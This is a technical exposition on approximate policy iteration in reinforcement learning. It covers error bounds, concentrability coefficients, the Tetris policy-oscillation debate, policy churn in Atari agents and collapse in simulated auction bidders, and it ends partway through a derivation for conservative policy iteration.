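In general, when the current policy stays in state k, the evaluator's estimate is ε too low in state k and ε too high in state k + 1. These errors produce an exact tie in state k + 1, so the mistake can move up one state. A slightly less negative reward for staying would turn each tie into a strict preference for staying.

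| Greedy steps taken | State where the policy stays | Reward per step there | Loss in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none above state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.80 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3.42 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 4 | −4.88 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 10 | −11.03 | 110.3 |
| no limit | ever higher | approaches −18 | approaches 180 |

The loss grows because the greedy step evaluates each action as if the old policy will be followed afterward. In the second round, moving from state 3 to state 2 looks bad mostly because the old policy would get stuck in state 2. The greedy step therefore selects staying in state 3, even though it fixes the old policy's mistake in state 2 in the same round. An error of 1 in two states is enough to change the choice in state 3 because that mistake already makes moving down look almost as bad as staying.

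Here the policy degrades without cycling. The chain has no end, so no policy recurs and the largest loss grows in every round, but most states may be unaffected. When the policy stays in state 10, an agent that starts in any lower state loses nothing, and one that starts in state 20 loses about 38, because it takes ten steps to reach the trap.

Lesner and Scherrer (2018) prove in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* that chains of this kind reach the limit exactly in every round, not just in the long run. Their proof covers the family of algorithms from value iteration to policy iteration, which differ in how far they carry each evaluation. A better guarantee therefore requires a different algorithm or further assumptions. For example, Scherrer and Lesner remove one factor of 1/(1 − γ) by using policies that loop through the results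 of several rounds.

The example requires errors of exactly the right size and sign that move up one state each round. The theorem allows such errors because it only assumes that they are no larger than ε. The errors of an evaluator with fixed features and weighting are much more constrained, because they depend only on the policy it evaluates. Bertsekas writes that the bound tends to be conservative in experiments but is still "far from reassuring" because γ is usually close to 1 and ε can be large.

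### A bound of 1,560 and a loss of 9.8

Bertsekas's two-state cycle shows how loose the bound can be. For the good policy of staying, the evaluator's estimate is 1.05 too low in state 1 and about 8.7 too high in state 2. With ε = 8.7 and γ = 0.9, the bound on long-run loss is about 1,560. When policy iteration switches to leaving, the loss in state 1 is 9.81, the most any policy in this problem could lose, since leaving earns nothing and the rewards are never negative.

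The bound is a product of three factors, and each is larger than it needs to be here.

| Factor | In the bound | In the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one wrong action | 15.6 | 1.86 |
| Number of wrong actions, discounted | 10 | 5.26 |
| Build-up over successive rounds | 10 | 1 |
| Product | 1,564 | 9.81 |

The first factor in the bound, 2γε, covers the case where the estimates are wrong by just enough to hide a loss of that size, but leaving once and then returning to the good policy loses only 1.86. The second covers a wrong action at every step, but the agent can leave only from state 1, where it spends every other step. The third covers losses that build up as they do in the chain. They don't build up here because the evaluation of the leaving policy is exact, so the next greedy step restores the good policy.

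### Long horizons

The long-run bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even after dividing by the horizon to get a loss per step. The average reward per step is roughly (1 − γ) times the discounted return, so the bound on the loss per step is 2γε/(1 − γ). Yet exact policy iteration works for problems without discounting, and Murthy and colleagues note that approximate policy iteration also performs much better on them than this bound suggests.

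Murthy and colleagues prove a finite bound under the extra condition that every policy can reach every state from every other state. Let q be the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. If the greedy step is exact, the eventual loss per step is at most 2ε/q, where ε is now the largest error in the relative values of states. The chain doesn't meet the condition, because a policy that stays in state 10 never reaches any other state.

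The bound can be very large because q can be tiny. In a problem with n states, q is at most 1/n, so the bound is at least 2nε. Murthy and colleagues suggest making the agent take a random action with a small probability at every step, which satisfies the condition in most problems with little loss of reward. This keeps q above zero, but q can still be extremely small if the agent reaches some state only through a long sequence of random actions.

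### Why the largest error is rarely known

The worst-estimated state determines ε, even if the agent almost never visits it. Monte Carlo returns from a state can show that its estimate is wrong, so testing some states gives a lower bound on ε. An upper bound requires knowledge of the untested states, which are almost all of the states in a large problem.

Training doesn't control ε either, as Munos points out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003). Because ε is the largest error over all states, it may even rise when a regression fits common states better at the expense of rare ones. Szepesvári and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require good accuracy over the whole state space.

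The same difficulty affects any bound that assumes a uniform error limit. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) lists possible sources for such a limit, including an exactly solved small problem, verified upper and lower limits on the optimal values, and an approximation theorem for the learning procedure. A statistical estimate needs a confidence statement to serve as a guarantee.

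### Bounds on the average error

Munos replaced the largest error with the kind of average error that regression minimises. This is the root-mean-square error with states weighted by μ, their distribution in the training data. In the two-state cycle, the agent visits state 2 only once in every 101 steps, so the average error is 1.36, although the largest error is 8.7.

A small average error guarantees little unless μ covers the states that matter for the next policy. Suppose that policy visits states with distribution ν. Its expected absolute error is the sum over states of ν(s) × |error(s)|. Writing ν(s) as μ(s) × ν(s)/μ(s) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

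expected error under ν ≤ c × average error under μ,

where c is the root-mean-square of the ratio ν(s)/μ(s), again weighted by μ. If ν and μ are the same, c is 1. If the new policy goes to states that are rare in the data, c is large. In the two-state cycle, leaving state 1 always leads to state 2, which makes up 1/101 of the data. The ratio is therefore 101 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, so c is √101, or about 10. Multiplying this by the average error of 1.36 gives a limit of 13.6 on the error in state 2, where the actual error is 8.7.

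The concentrability coefficient extends this comparison to all future steps. It starts from the distribution ρ of starting states for which we want to know the loss. For each number of steps j, it considers where the agent could be after following any sequence of j policies from ρ, and takes the largest c that any such sequence can produce. The coefficient C is a weighted average of these numbers, in which distant steps count less. In the version that Lesner and Scherrer derive, the expected loss from ρ is in the long run at most

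2γCε̄/(1 − γ)²,

where ε̄ is an upper limit on the average error in every round. The dependence on γ is the same as before, and C is the price of replacing the largest error with an average.

*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) refined the coefficient in two ways. First, it replaced the largest value of the ratio ν/μ, used in earlier results, with the root-mean-square. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time in a state that makes up 0.001% of the data and otherwise matches the data. The largest ratio is 1,000, and the older bounds would multiply the average error by its square root, about 32. The root-mean-square ratio is 3.3. Second, it restricted the sequences of policies, so that each term in the coefficient involves the optimal policy and at most two others, where the older coefficient allows a different policy at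 every future step.

They also say that, with uniform data over N states, their bound grows as N to the power of 1/4, compared with the square root of N before. This appears to be a slip, because the constant in their theorem contains the square of c, and taking its root gives the square root of N again. The example with states A and B shows that slower growth is impossible. If we add N − 2 states that the agent never visits and the evaluator gets right, the average error under uniform data falls to ε√(2/N), but the loss stays at 2γε/(1 − γ). The loss divided by the average error therefore grows as the square root of N.

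C is usually impossible to compute for a real problem, as Farahmand and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the transition probabilities and on policies that the process may never produce. A finite coefficient is therefore mostly useful for identifying what makes a problem hard.

### Zero average error and the worst policy

The coefficient is infinite if some policy can reach a state that is absent from the data. This happens in the worst-case example from Young and Sutton, where approximate policy iteration settles on the left path with an average error of zero. The better path, on the right, goes through C, which has probability 0 in the data and probability 1 at the second step of the optimal policy. The bound is then zero times infinity, so it does not limit the loss.

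Random exploration makes the coefficient finite but helps less than one might expect. If the agent goes right in a fraction x of episodes, state C makes up x/3 of the data, so c for an agent in C is √(3/x). The aggregated values no longer fit every visited state, and the average error becomes √(6x(1 − x)).

| Episodes going right | Average error | c for state C | Limit on the error in C | Actual error in C |
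|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.22 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.70 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 2.97 |
| approaching 0 | approaches 0 | grows without limit | approaches 4.24 | approaches 3 |

As the agent explores less, the average error falls towards zero, but the error doubles in the state that the greedy step depends on. Someone who monitored only the average error would think the evaluator was improving. The average error multiplied by c is a better guide because it stays above the actual error throughout.

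The example also shows a limit of the standard theorems, which assume the same distribution μ in every round. When each round collects data with its own policy, μ changes with the policy. If that policy stops visiting part of the state space, later rounds lose coverage they would need.

### Which rounds matter most

The recurrence for the long-run bound also determines how much each round's error counts. If the error in round k is εₖ, each round shrinks the earlier losses by γ and adds up to 2γεₖ/(1 − γ). After K rounds, numbered from 0, the error from round k therefore has a weight proportional to γ^(K − 1 − k). Farahmand and colleagues prove that average errors have a similar weighting, with weights

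αₖ = (1 − γ)γ^(K − k − 1)/(1 − γ^(K + 1)).

With γ = 0.9 and many rounds, the error in the last round has a weight of 0.1, the error ten rounds earlier has 0.035, and the error fifty rounds earlier has about 0.0005. With γ = 0.99, the weight takes 69 rounds to fall by half, so in a run of ten rounds all the errors count almost equally.

Farahmand and colleagues conclude that it is better to use more data, or a more powerful evaluator, in the later rounds. They tested this on a chain of 100 states with two actions, using value iteration with a separate value for each state. They compared equal batches of samples with batches that grew exponentially, drawing a fresh batch every 20 iterations and keeping the total number of samples almost the same. The growing batches gave a clearly lower error. Because the test used no function approximation, it shows only the effect of sampling noise.

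Early errors fade in this way only if later evaluations are accurate regardless of what happened before. In Young and Sutton's start-dependent example, the first greedy step decides which path the agent follows, and the agent then never collects the data that would correct that decision. The early error therefore persists, even though its weight in the formula is negligible.

### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

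Recent work mostly replaces the worst case over all policies with quantities specific to a policy or problem. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds* considers a single greedy step in problems that run until they reach a final state. It multiplies the limit on the loss in each state by the expected number of visits to that state under the policy the agent follows. The actual loss in the two-state cycle, 1.86 × 5.26, is a product of this kind. The resulting bound can be much smaller than a worst-case bound, but it requires calculating or estimating the visits and justifying the limit for each state.

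*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) studies a form of approximate value iteration and limits how much a single transition can amplify an average error to a factor B. Repeated errors can't build up without limit if γB is below 1. The influence of the first estimate after M rounds is then proportional to (γB)^M, and once it is smaller than the errors made in each round, further rounds hardly improve the guarantee. The condition is strict when the horizon is long. B must be below about 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and about 1.01 for γ = 0.99.

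Without discounting, more rounds can make the guarantee worse. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) analyses a method that mixes each new estimate with the initial one, whose weight shrinks over time. After K rounds, its bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/K and an error term proportional to K. The bound is smallest at an intermediate number of rounds, which is higher when the errors are smaller.

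*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) proves a bound for continuous-time systems in which the influence of the initial policy halves every two rounds. The remaining error depends on how well the data cover the possible actions, and weaker coverage makes the bound fall more slowly as the evaluation improves. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) proves that a method with smoother policy changes converges geometrically without extra assumptions about the features, but only up to an approximation error. All of these results still require knowing how wrong the evaluator is in the states that matter.

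### What the bounds can predict

The bounds guarantee that the loss goes to zero as the evaluation error does, but in a finite problem the loss reaches zero while the error is still positive. If the best action in a state is better than every other by more than 2γε, the errors can't change the choice. For the machine under its optimal policy, the smallest such gap is 0.107, in the worn state, so with γ = 0.9 any ε below about 0.059 is harmless. The straight-line evaluator was within 0.04 of every true value and kept the optimal policy, while the error of 0.2 in the broken state led to the wrong action. The bounds don't capture this threshold because they increase in proportion to ε from zero.

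They are also a poor way to choose between evaluation methods. The table lists the errors that the four methods from the two-state example make when evaluating the good policy.

| Method | Largest error | Half the spread of errors | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, equal weights | 4.3 | 3.2 | leave |
| Bootstrapped, on-policy weights | 8.7 | 4.9 | leave |
| Bootstrapped, equal weights | 9.4 | 0.7 | stay |
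| Monte Carlo, on-policy weights | 10.4 | 5.3 | leave |

The classical bound is lowest for the first method and more than twice as high for the third, the only one that keeps the good policy. The third method ranks first when the methods are compared by half the spread of their errors, because it underestimates both states' values by nearly the same amount. Staying is better than leaving by 1.86, so half the spread must be below 1.86/(2 × 0.9), or 1.04, to guarantee the right choice, and only the third method meets this condition.

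Neither measure predicts whether a process that makes a wrong choice will cycle, settle or recover. That depends on how the errors change from one policy to the next, and the bounds account only for the size of the errors. The threshold test is also hard to apply in practice, because calculating the gap between two actions requires the true values that the evaluator was supposed to supply.

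## Has this been seen outside constructed examples?

Researchers have often seen an agent improve and then get worse in problems that nobody built to make it fail. They have rarely shown that its policies were cycling. A falling score can also come from sampling noise, a programming error, or one bad step that later rounds never undo. Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

1. The true return fell. The scores of successive policies can establish this.
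2. The policies cycled. The same policies, or ones that choose the same actions almost everywhere, must return in the same order.
3. Approximation caused the cycle. The cycle must continue without sampling noise, and stop once the evaluator has enough parameters.

Anyone can check all three by hand in Bertsekas's two-state example. In a large problem, checking the second requires comparing policies over many states, and checking the third requires changing only the evaluator. The longest dispute over this kind of evidence concerns Tetris.

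### Tetris with 22 features

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall onto a board, and the player chooses where to drop each one and how to rotate it. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. The score is the number of rows removed. Every game ends eventually, whatever the player does, so the problem needs no discount factor. The value of a board is the expected number of rows still to be removed, and the greedy step picks the placement that maximizes the number of rows removed immediately plus the estimated value of the resulting board.

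Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996), in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, trained a Tetris player with a linear evaluator. Its 22 features are the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height, the number of holes (empty cells with a full cell above them) and a constant. In their method, λ policy iteration, λ determines how far each evaluation goes. The method is value iteration at λ = 0 and policy iteration at λ = 1.

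The score rose within a few iterations and then gradually fell by a large amount. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) quotes them calling this an "intriguing phenomenon" that they could not explain and that occurred with every successful method they tried.

Other researchers then applied different methods to the same features. The scores below come from Wagner's literature review and from the one by Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*.

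| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| λ policy iteration (1996) | 3,200 |
| Linear programming | 4,700 |
| Kakade's natural policy gradient | 6,800 |
| Approximate Newton method | 14,000 |
| Dynamic programming with a much lower discount factor | 20,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | 350,000 to 900,000 |

In his 2011 slides, Bertsekas puts most of the dynamic programming and gradient scores between 3,000 and 6,000, and random search between 600,000 and 900,000. Small differences in the rules affect these scores. For example, Scherrer attributes a twofold difference to a board with 19 rows instead of 20.

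The cross-entropy method searches for weights at random, without estimating values. It draws many sets of weights, plays games with each, keeps the best (typically a tenth), and draws the next sets from a distribution fitted to those. Like the other players, the resulting player picks the placement with the highest weighted sum of the same features. The parameter space therefore contains weights whose greedy policy scores about a hundred times as much as those most value-based methods found.

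This gap shows that the features can express a good policy, but not why fitting values fails to find one. The process could cycle among poor policies, settle on one of them as in Young and Sutton's worst-case example, or wander because its estimates are noisy.

In 2010 Bertsekas wrote that the gap, together with the 1996 learning curves, suggests that oscillations between poor policies seriously hamper policy iteration in Tetris. But linear programming and the policy gradient method also scored only a few thousand, although neither repeatedly takes full greedy steps. Bertsekas suggested that related phenomena might affect those methods too. A simpler possibility is that all these methods share a problem other than oscillation.

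### Wagner's test

Wagner tested this explanation by varying how greedy the steps were. The experiments used the 22 features and an initial policy that scored about 20, and updated the policy after every 100 games. They compared three methods:

- soft-greedy policy iteration, with softmax temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001;
- the natural actor-critic method, with a range of step lengths;
- the version with capped parameters, which imitates greedy iteration, with steps of length 10¹⁰.

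A suitable amount of softening avoided the decline. The capped method improved quickly and then declined, as greedy updates did, while the ordinary actor-critic method improved more slowly at every step length. With a different estimator of action values, soft-greedy iteration and the capped method both reached about 50,000 within two iterations, but neither stayed at that level. That score was more than twice the best dynamic programming score in the table.

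Softer steps helped, as they should if the greedy steps were overshooting. But softer steps also make the agent try more placements and see more kinds of boards, which can improve the evaluation, so either effect could explain the benefit.

Wagner also looked for the conditions under which overshooting occurs. In several runs, the return along successive estimated gradient directions peaked at a finite distance, so a longer step would have gone past the peak. But the peaks usually formed something like a ridge with an open end, rather than an enclosed hill that could trap the process. With suitable settings, the oscillations were "mainly transient".

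All the methods had the same numerical problem. An evaluator that fits weights by least squares solves a system of linear equations, and the system's condition number limits how much a relative error in the inputs can grow in the solution. With one of the two estimators, Wagner typically found condition numbers above 10⁹ by the time learning stalled. At that level, an error of one part in a billion can, in the worst case, change the weights by as much as their own size, and averages over 100 games are much less accurate than that.

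Such a system can arise when a policy keeps producing similar boards. For example, if the maximum height and the column heights always rise and fall together, the data can't determine how much weight each should get. Wagner names insufficient exploration and the estimators themselves as possible sources of the instability, and concludes that oscillation is probably not the main cause of either the decline or the low scores.

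The link between instability and poor scores is a correlation. In runs with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.975 and 1, the values that were too high gave both lower scores and severe ill-conditioning. But a lower discount factor also reduces the noise in the returns, which could itself raise the score. Wagner reports no run that improved the conditioning without changing anything else.

### An error at the end of the game

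The 1996 decline has a more specific explanation. Scherrer repeated the experiment with the same features and 100 training games per policy update, running each setting of λ ten times. The score first fell from about 30 to 0, which Scherrer attributes to a poor initial value estimate, and started to improve after about ten iterations. It then reached about 4,000 for a wide range of λ and did not later decline as it had in 1996.

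Scherrer reproduced the decline by changing how the program values a finished game. No more rows can be cleared after the game ends, so the value of the final board must be zero. The modified program instead used the evaluator's estimate for that board, based on its heights and holes. The learning curves then resembled those from 1996, and the weights diverged.

To see why this matters, suppose that every game consists of one board, from which the player removes one row, and a final board. The evaluator gives both boards the same value, v. With the correct rule, the targets are 1 for the first board and 0 for the final one, so the fitted value is 0.5 in every round. With the modified rule, the targets are 1 + v and v, so the fitted value is v + 0.5 and rises by 0.5 every round without limit. Without discounting, only the zero at the end of the game fixes the overall level of the estimates,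 and the modified rule removes it.

The preprint proposes this only as a possible explanation for the 1996 results, because the curves are similar. The journal version of *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2013) is more definite and attributes the difference to a "minor implementation error". If that is right, a programming mistake caused the decline in the best-known example of policy oscillation in a large problem.

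Two observations remain unexplained. Performance also declined in Wagner's own runs with nearly greedy steps, which the correction explains only if the program used for those runs contained the same error. The corrected method still scored 4,000, a small fraction of random search's score with the same features.

Noise may explain part of this second gap. At λ = 1, where the method is ordinary approximate policy iteration with Monte Carlo returns, Scherrer's runs never improved, probably because the targets varied too much. For example, suppose a policy removes 4,000 rows per game on average, and a careless placement adds a 0.1% risk of losing immediately. That placement lowers the expected score by about 4 rows. If every move carries about the same small risk of ending the game, the standard deviation of the scores is about equal to their average. Estimating the difference between two boards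 from 100 games each then gives a standard error of about 570 rows, and reducing it to 4 rows would take about two million games from each board.

### Learning the policy instead of the values

Gabillon and colleagues proposed in 2013 that good policies in Tetris are easier to represent than their value functions. They tested this with classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), which gives the policy its own weights. Each round has three steps.

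1. The algorithm takes a sample of boards, tries every placement on each, and plays a few more moves with the current policy. The rows removed, plus a value estimate for the last board, give an estimated value for each placement.
2. It fits the value function to these results.
3. It searches for policy weights that lose as little as possible on the sampled boards, where the loss on each board is the gap between the best placement's estimated value and that of the placement the policy chooses.

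The last step uses the stored results and plays no new games. A simpler variant, direct policy iteration, omits the value function and only counts the rows removed during the short continuations.

On the full-size board, CBMPI cleared an average of 21 million rows after six rounds, and its best policy averaged 51 million, a record at the time. The cross-entropy method reached 20 million after eight rounds, but used 1.7 billion simulated moves compared with CBMPI's 256 million. Direct policy iteration reached 12 million rows, and λ policy iteration reached 2,500 rows at best.

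These numbers are not comparable with the earlier scores of a few thousand, because Gabillon and colleagues used a different set of nine features. Six of these came from a controller that a programmer had tuned by hand to clear about five million rows. λ policy iteration also used only 620,000 simulated moves per round, while CBMPI used 16 million. Results on a board with 10 rows instead of 20 separate the effect of the features from that of the method.

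| Method | 22 standard features | Nine newer features |
|---|---|---|
| λ policy iteration | 350 | 400 |
| Cross-entropy method | 500 | 3,000 |
| Direct policy iteration | about 500 | 3,400 |
| CBMPI | about 500 | 4,300 |

With the standard features, all four methods scored fairly close to one another, although the last two needed ten times as much data as they did with the newer features. The newer features raised the cross-entropy score sixfold but hardly helped λ policy iteration, which supports the idea that fitting values is the bottleneck. Adding five more features for λ policy iteration raised its score only to 800.

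A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected in a published review that the paper doesn't explain why the features suit value functions so badly. A likely reason is that some of the newer features describe the last move, such as how high the piece landed and how many of its cells disappeared. These features help rank placements but contain little information about how long the game will last.

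Gabillon and colleagues also found that CBMPI performed significantly better when its training boards included many different heights. This agrees with Wagner's suspicion about insufficient exploration, and with Koller and Parr's four-state example, where weighting all states equally ended the cycle. But the boards came from games played by a very good existing controller, so CBMPI depended on a strong player for its data.

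None of this shows whether the value-based method was cycling, because the learning curves are averages over 100 runs. If individual runs alternated between better and worse policies at different times, the average could still look flat.

### Policy churn in neural networks

*Policy churn* is the rapid change of the greedy policy while a neural network learns action values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured it in two agents that learn to play Atari games, DoubleDQN and R2D2. When an agent's target network was exactly one update behind its current network, the researchers gave both networks the same batch of stored game situations and counted how often their preferred actions differed.

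A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, averaged over 15 games. At about 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action a million times in an average state. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

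Large policy changes didn't necessarily lower scores. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions after the score had levelled off near perfect. Many such changes are harmless, for example when going up then left leads to the same place as going left then up. The changes can even help, because they make the agent try different actions. In several games the agent did well without any deliberate random exploration, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also made it act with a rarely updated copy of the network.

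The paper also has an experimental reason to distinguish churn from oscillation. Wider and deeper networks churned more, whereas a cycle caused by limited capacity should become less likely as a network grows.

Another of its experiments gives a stronger reason. After 50 million frames of training, the researchers fixed the policy that produced the data and trained the network only to predict that policy's Monte Carlo returns. The greedy policy no longer affected the values to be fitted, so the usual kind of cycle was impossible, but churn continued at a similar level. It fell sharply only when the researchers froze the network and trained just a linear function on top of it. They conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state and action.

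The measurement doesn't test for a cycle. With at most 18 actions, a state whose preferred action changes a million times must return to earlier choices, but the policy as a whole may never repeat. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* connects churn with one kind of decline. In 2021, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney found that a copy of a well-performing agent could collapse when it continued to learn only from data produced by a fixed version of itself. Rapid changes in the preferred action in states that are rare in such data may partly explain the collapse.

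### A collapse in simulated auctions

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies agents that learn to bid for advertising space. Each episode has five auctions against a competitor that always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a payment that depends on how many auctions it won, and the highest possible total is 25.

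The best bid is just above 5. Slightly lower bids lose, and an agent that loses every auction earns zero. Once its policy makes winning bids rare, the agent gets little information that could help it return to them. Kumar and colleagues call a lasting drop to near-zero reward after initial learning *zero collapse*.

They trained REINFORCE, with and without a learned baseline that reduces noise, and an actor-critic method with a bootstrapping critic. The initial bids averaged 10, so every agent started by winning. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, performance in all three actor-critic runs improved, then dropped to almost nothing and stayed there for the rest of training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the collapse came earlier. With a rate of 10⁻⁹, learning was slow and no run collapsed within the 500 rounds of training.

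To see what the critic had learned, Kumar and colleagues repeated one of these runs and stopped it near the point of collapse. They then compared the critic's values with values from simulation in a situation with two auctions left.

| Current bid | Simulated value | Value according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 (loses) | 10 | 0 |
| Just above 5 (wins) | 15 | −5 |

Winning is better than losing by 5, but the critic rated it worse by 5. Both columns correctly include the immediate payment of about 5. The error was in the value of the last auction and the final payment. In the simulation, this value was about 10 after a loss and 20 after a win, but the critic estimated it as close to zero in both cases. The critic therefore counted the payment for winning but almost none of the benefit, which pushed the actor toward lower bids. Smaller steps would only slow the drop in bids.

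The optimiser comparison tested plain gradient descent against Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each parameter. These runs lasted 1,000 rounds and used a smoother output function for the policy. The table combines three runs at each of three learning rates.

| Method | Optimiser | High reward at the end | Collapsed | Other failure or low reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | gradient descent | 3 | 6 | 0 |
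| Actor-critic | Adam | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | gradient descent | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| REINFORCE | Adam | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | gradient descent | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Adam | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Adam therefore didn't prevent collapse in the actor-critic method. The totals can't be used to rank the optimisers, because each had its own set of learning rates and higher rates produced most of the failures. The threshold for "high reward" is also low, at an average of 5 out of 25 over the last 100 rounds.

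Kumar and colleagues also limited the size of each update, which kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run with the original output function. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed, including all three that combined the limit with the smoother output at the highest setting.

These results come from one simulated auction with a fixed opponent, three random seeds per setting, and networks with only four units in each hidden layer. The critic's reversed ranking comes from one situation in one repeated run, which wasn't an exact replay of the original. The reversal is a plausible cause of that collapse, but Kumar and colleagues didn't correct the critic and check whether the collapse disappeared. REINFORCE also collapsed without a critic, so a critic isn't necessary for a collapse. The runs stayed near zero instead of returning to good policies, so they are examples of degradation without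 oscillation.

### Which study supports which claim

| Study | Did returns fall? | Did policies cycle? | Did approximation cause a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsekas and Ioffe, Tetris | yes | not established | doubtful, since a programming error reproduces the decline |
| Wagner, Tetris | yes, with nearly greedy steps | mainly for short periods | not established; numerical instability seems more important |
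| Scherrer, Tetris | at first, and later only with the error | not established | no evidence |
| Gabillon and colleagues, Tetris | the value-based method stalled at a low score | averaging could hide it | no evidence of a cycle, but fitting values seems to be the bottleneck |
| *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Atari | not in general | actions changed constantly, but nobody tested for a cycle | unlikely |
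| Kumar and colleagues, auctions | yes | no, the collapsed runs stayed near zero | no cycle to explain |

The first claim has good evidence from both linear evaluators and neural networks. Wagner's short-lived oscillations are the closest example of the second. The third has support only from constructed problems, including Gopalan and Thoppe's DQN-style runs on two states. The lack of examples from larger problems is weak evidence that such cycles are rare there, because most of these experiments measured scores or changes in the policy, not whether an earlier policy had returned.

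## Which changes prevent cycling or decline, and what do they cost?

Several changes to approximate policy iteration can rule out cycles or limit the decline. They change how the evaluator fits, how far the policy moves in each round, or which policy the agent finally follows. None guarantees that the true return rises at every step unless the evaluator is nearly exact.

### A condition that rules out cycles

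In his 2010 paper, Bertsekas gives a condition under which the process must stop. Let U be the evaluator's estimates for the current policy, and let TU be the one-step bootstrapped targets that follow from them under that policy. The approximation operator M turns any list of targets into values that the evaluator can represent, for example by averaging within groups. The evaluation solves U = MTU. The theorem has three conditions:

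- M preserves order (raising some targets never lowers a fitted value) and is the same for every policy.
- The equation has exactly one solution for each policy.
- Refitting to new targets over and over converges to that solution from any start.

The proof is the one for exact policy iteration, with estimates in place of true values. T′ and U′ belong to the new policy.

1. The greedy step picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so T′U ≥ TU in every state.
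2. M preserves order, so MT′U ≥ MTU = U.
3. MT′ also preserves order. Applying it repeatedly gives a rising chain from U to U′, so U′ ≥ U.
4. There are finitely many policies, so the estimates can't keep rising. Once U′ = U, the new policy is greedy for its own estimates and the process stops.

If the process stops, the tighter error bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) applies. But the theorem is about the estimated values, and the true values can fall while the estimates rise.

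Aggregation with fixed weights meets all three conditions, even when states belong partly to several groups. Averaging preserves order and can't widen the largest gap between two lists of values. Discounting shrinks that gap in every refit, so the refits converge.

Least squares with fixed weights preserves order if the features are never negative and are orthogonal under those weights. At most one such feature can be nonzero in each state. The 22 Tetris features don't meet this condition, because column heights, holes and the constant are usually all positive at once. Bertsekas calls this restriction the main drawback of aggregation.

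The evaluator in the two-state example has only one feature, with values 1 and 2, so its fit preserves order whenever the weights are fixed. The third condition then determines whether the cycle stops. If state 1 has less than 73% of the weight, repeated refitting converges for both policies, and the process settles on staying, the good policy. Above 73%, refitting diverges for the policy of leaving, and solving that policy's equation directly still gives the cycle. Data from the staying policy would put 99% of the weight on state 1.

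### Why aggregated examples still oscillate

One of Young and Sutton's examples oscillates even though their evaluators use aggregation. The aggregation weights depend on the policy, so M changes from round to round. The second line of the proof then fails because the old estimates solve the equation with the old M, but the new policy has a different M.

In that example, the left path through B and D gives rewards of −1 and 1, and the right path through C and E gives −1 and 3. B and E share one value, and C and D share another. Suppose we fix the weights within each group and use bootstrapped evaluation, as the theorem requires. With equal weights, the value for B and E is the average of −1 + (value for C and D) and 3, and the value for C and D is the average of −1 + (value for B and E) and 1. Solving these equations gives 1.33 for B and E and 0.67 for C and D.

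The agent's only choice is at A, so neither value depends on the policy any more. The policy therefore stops changing after the first greedy step, which ends the cycle. The table shows where the process stops for weights taken from three different policies.

| Share of episodes going right in the data behind the weights | Value for B and E | Value for C and D | Final policy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
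| 10% | 0.13 | 0.81 | right | 2 |
| 50% (equal weights) | 1.33 | 0.67 | left | 0 |
| 90% | 2.77 | 1.69 | left | 0 |

Data from a mostly good policy lead to the bad policy because they contain many visits to E, whose high value makes B look attractive. Only weights from a policy that goes right in less than 29% of episodes lead to the better path.

When the weights are equal and the run starts on the right path, one step raises the estimate for A from 0.67 to 1.33 but lowers the true return from 2 to 0.

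### Moving a small distance towards the greedy policy

Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration in 2002. At each step, the agent follows the greedy policy with a small probability α and otherwise follows the old policy. If the evaluation is exact, a small enough α guarantees a higher true return.

The guarantee depends on three quantities. Let g(s) be the amount by which the greedy action's value in state s exceeds the old policy's average value there.

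- G is the average of g over the states that the old policy visits, with early visits counting more because of discounting.
- S is the difference between the largest and smallest g.
- D is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is 2 in a state where they always act differently and 0 where they agree.

The mixed policy improves the return by α/(1 − γ) times the average of g over the states that the *mixed* policy visits. Those visits differ from the old policy's by at most αγD/(1 − γ) in total, which can lower the average of g by at most half that amount times S. Therefore

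improvement ≥ [αG − α²γDS/(2(1 − γ))]/(1 − γ).

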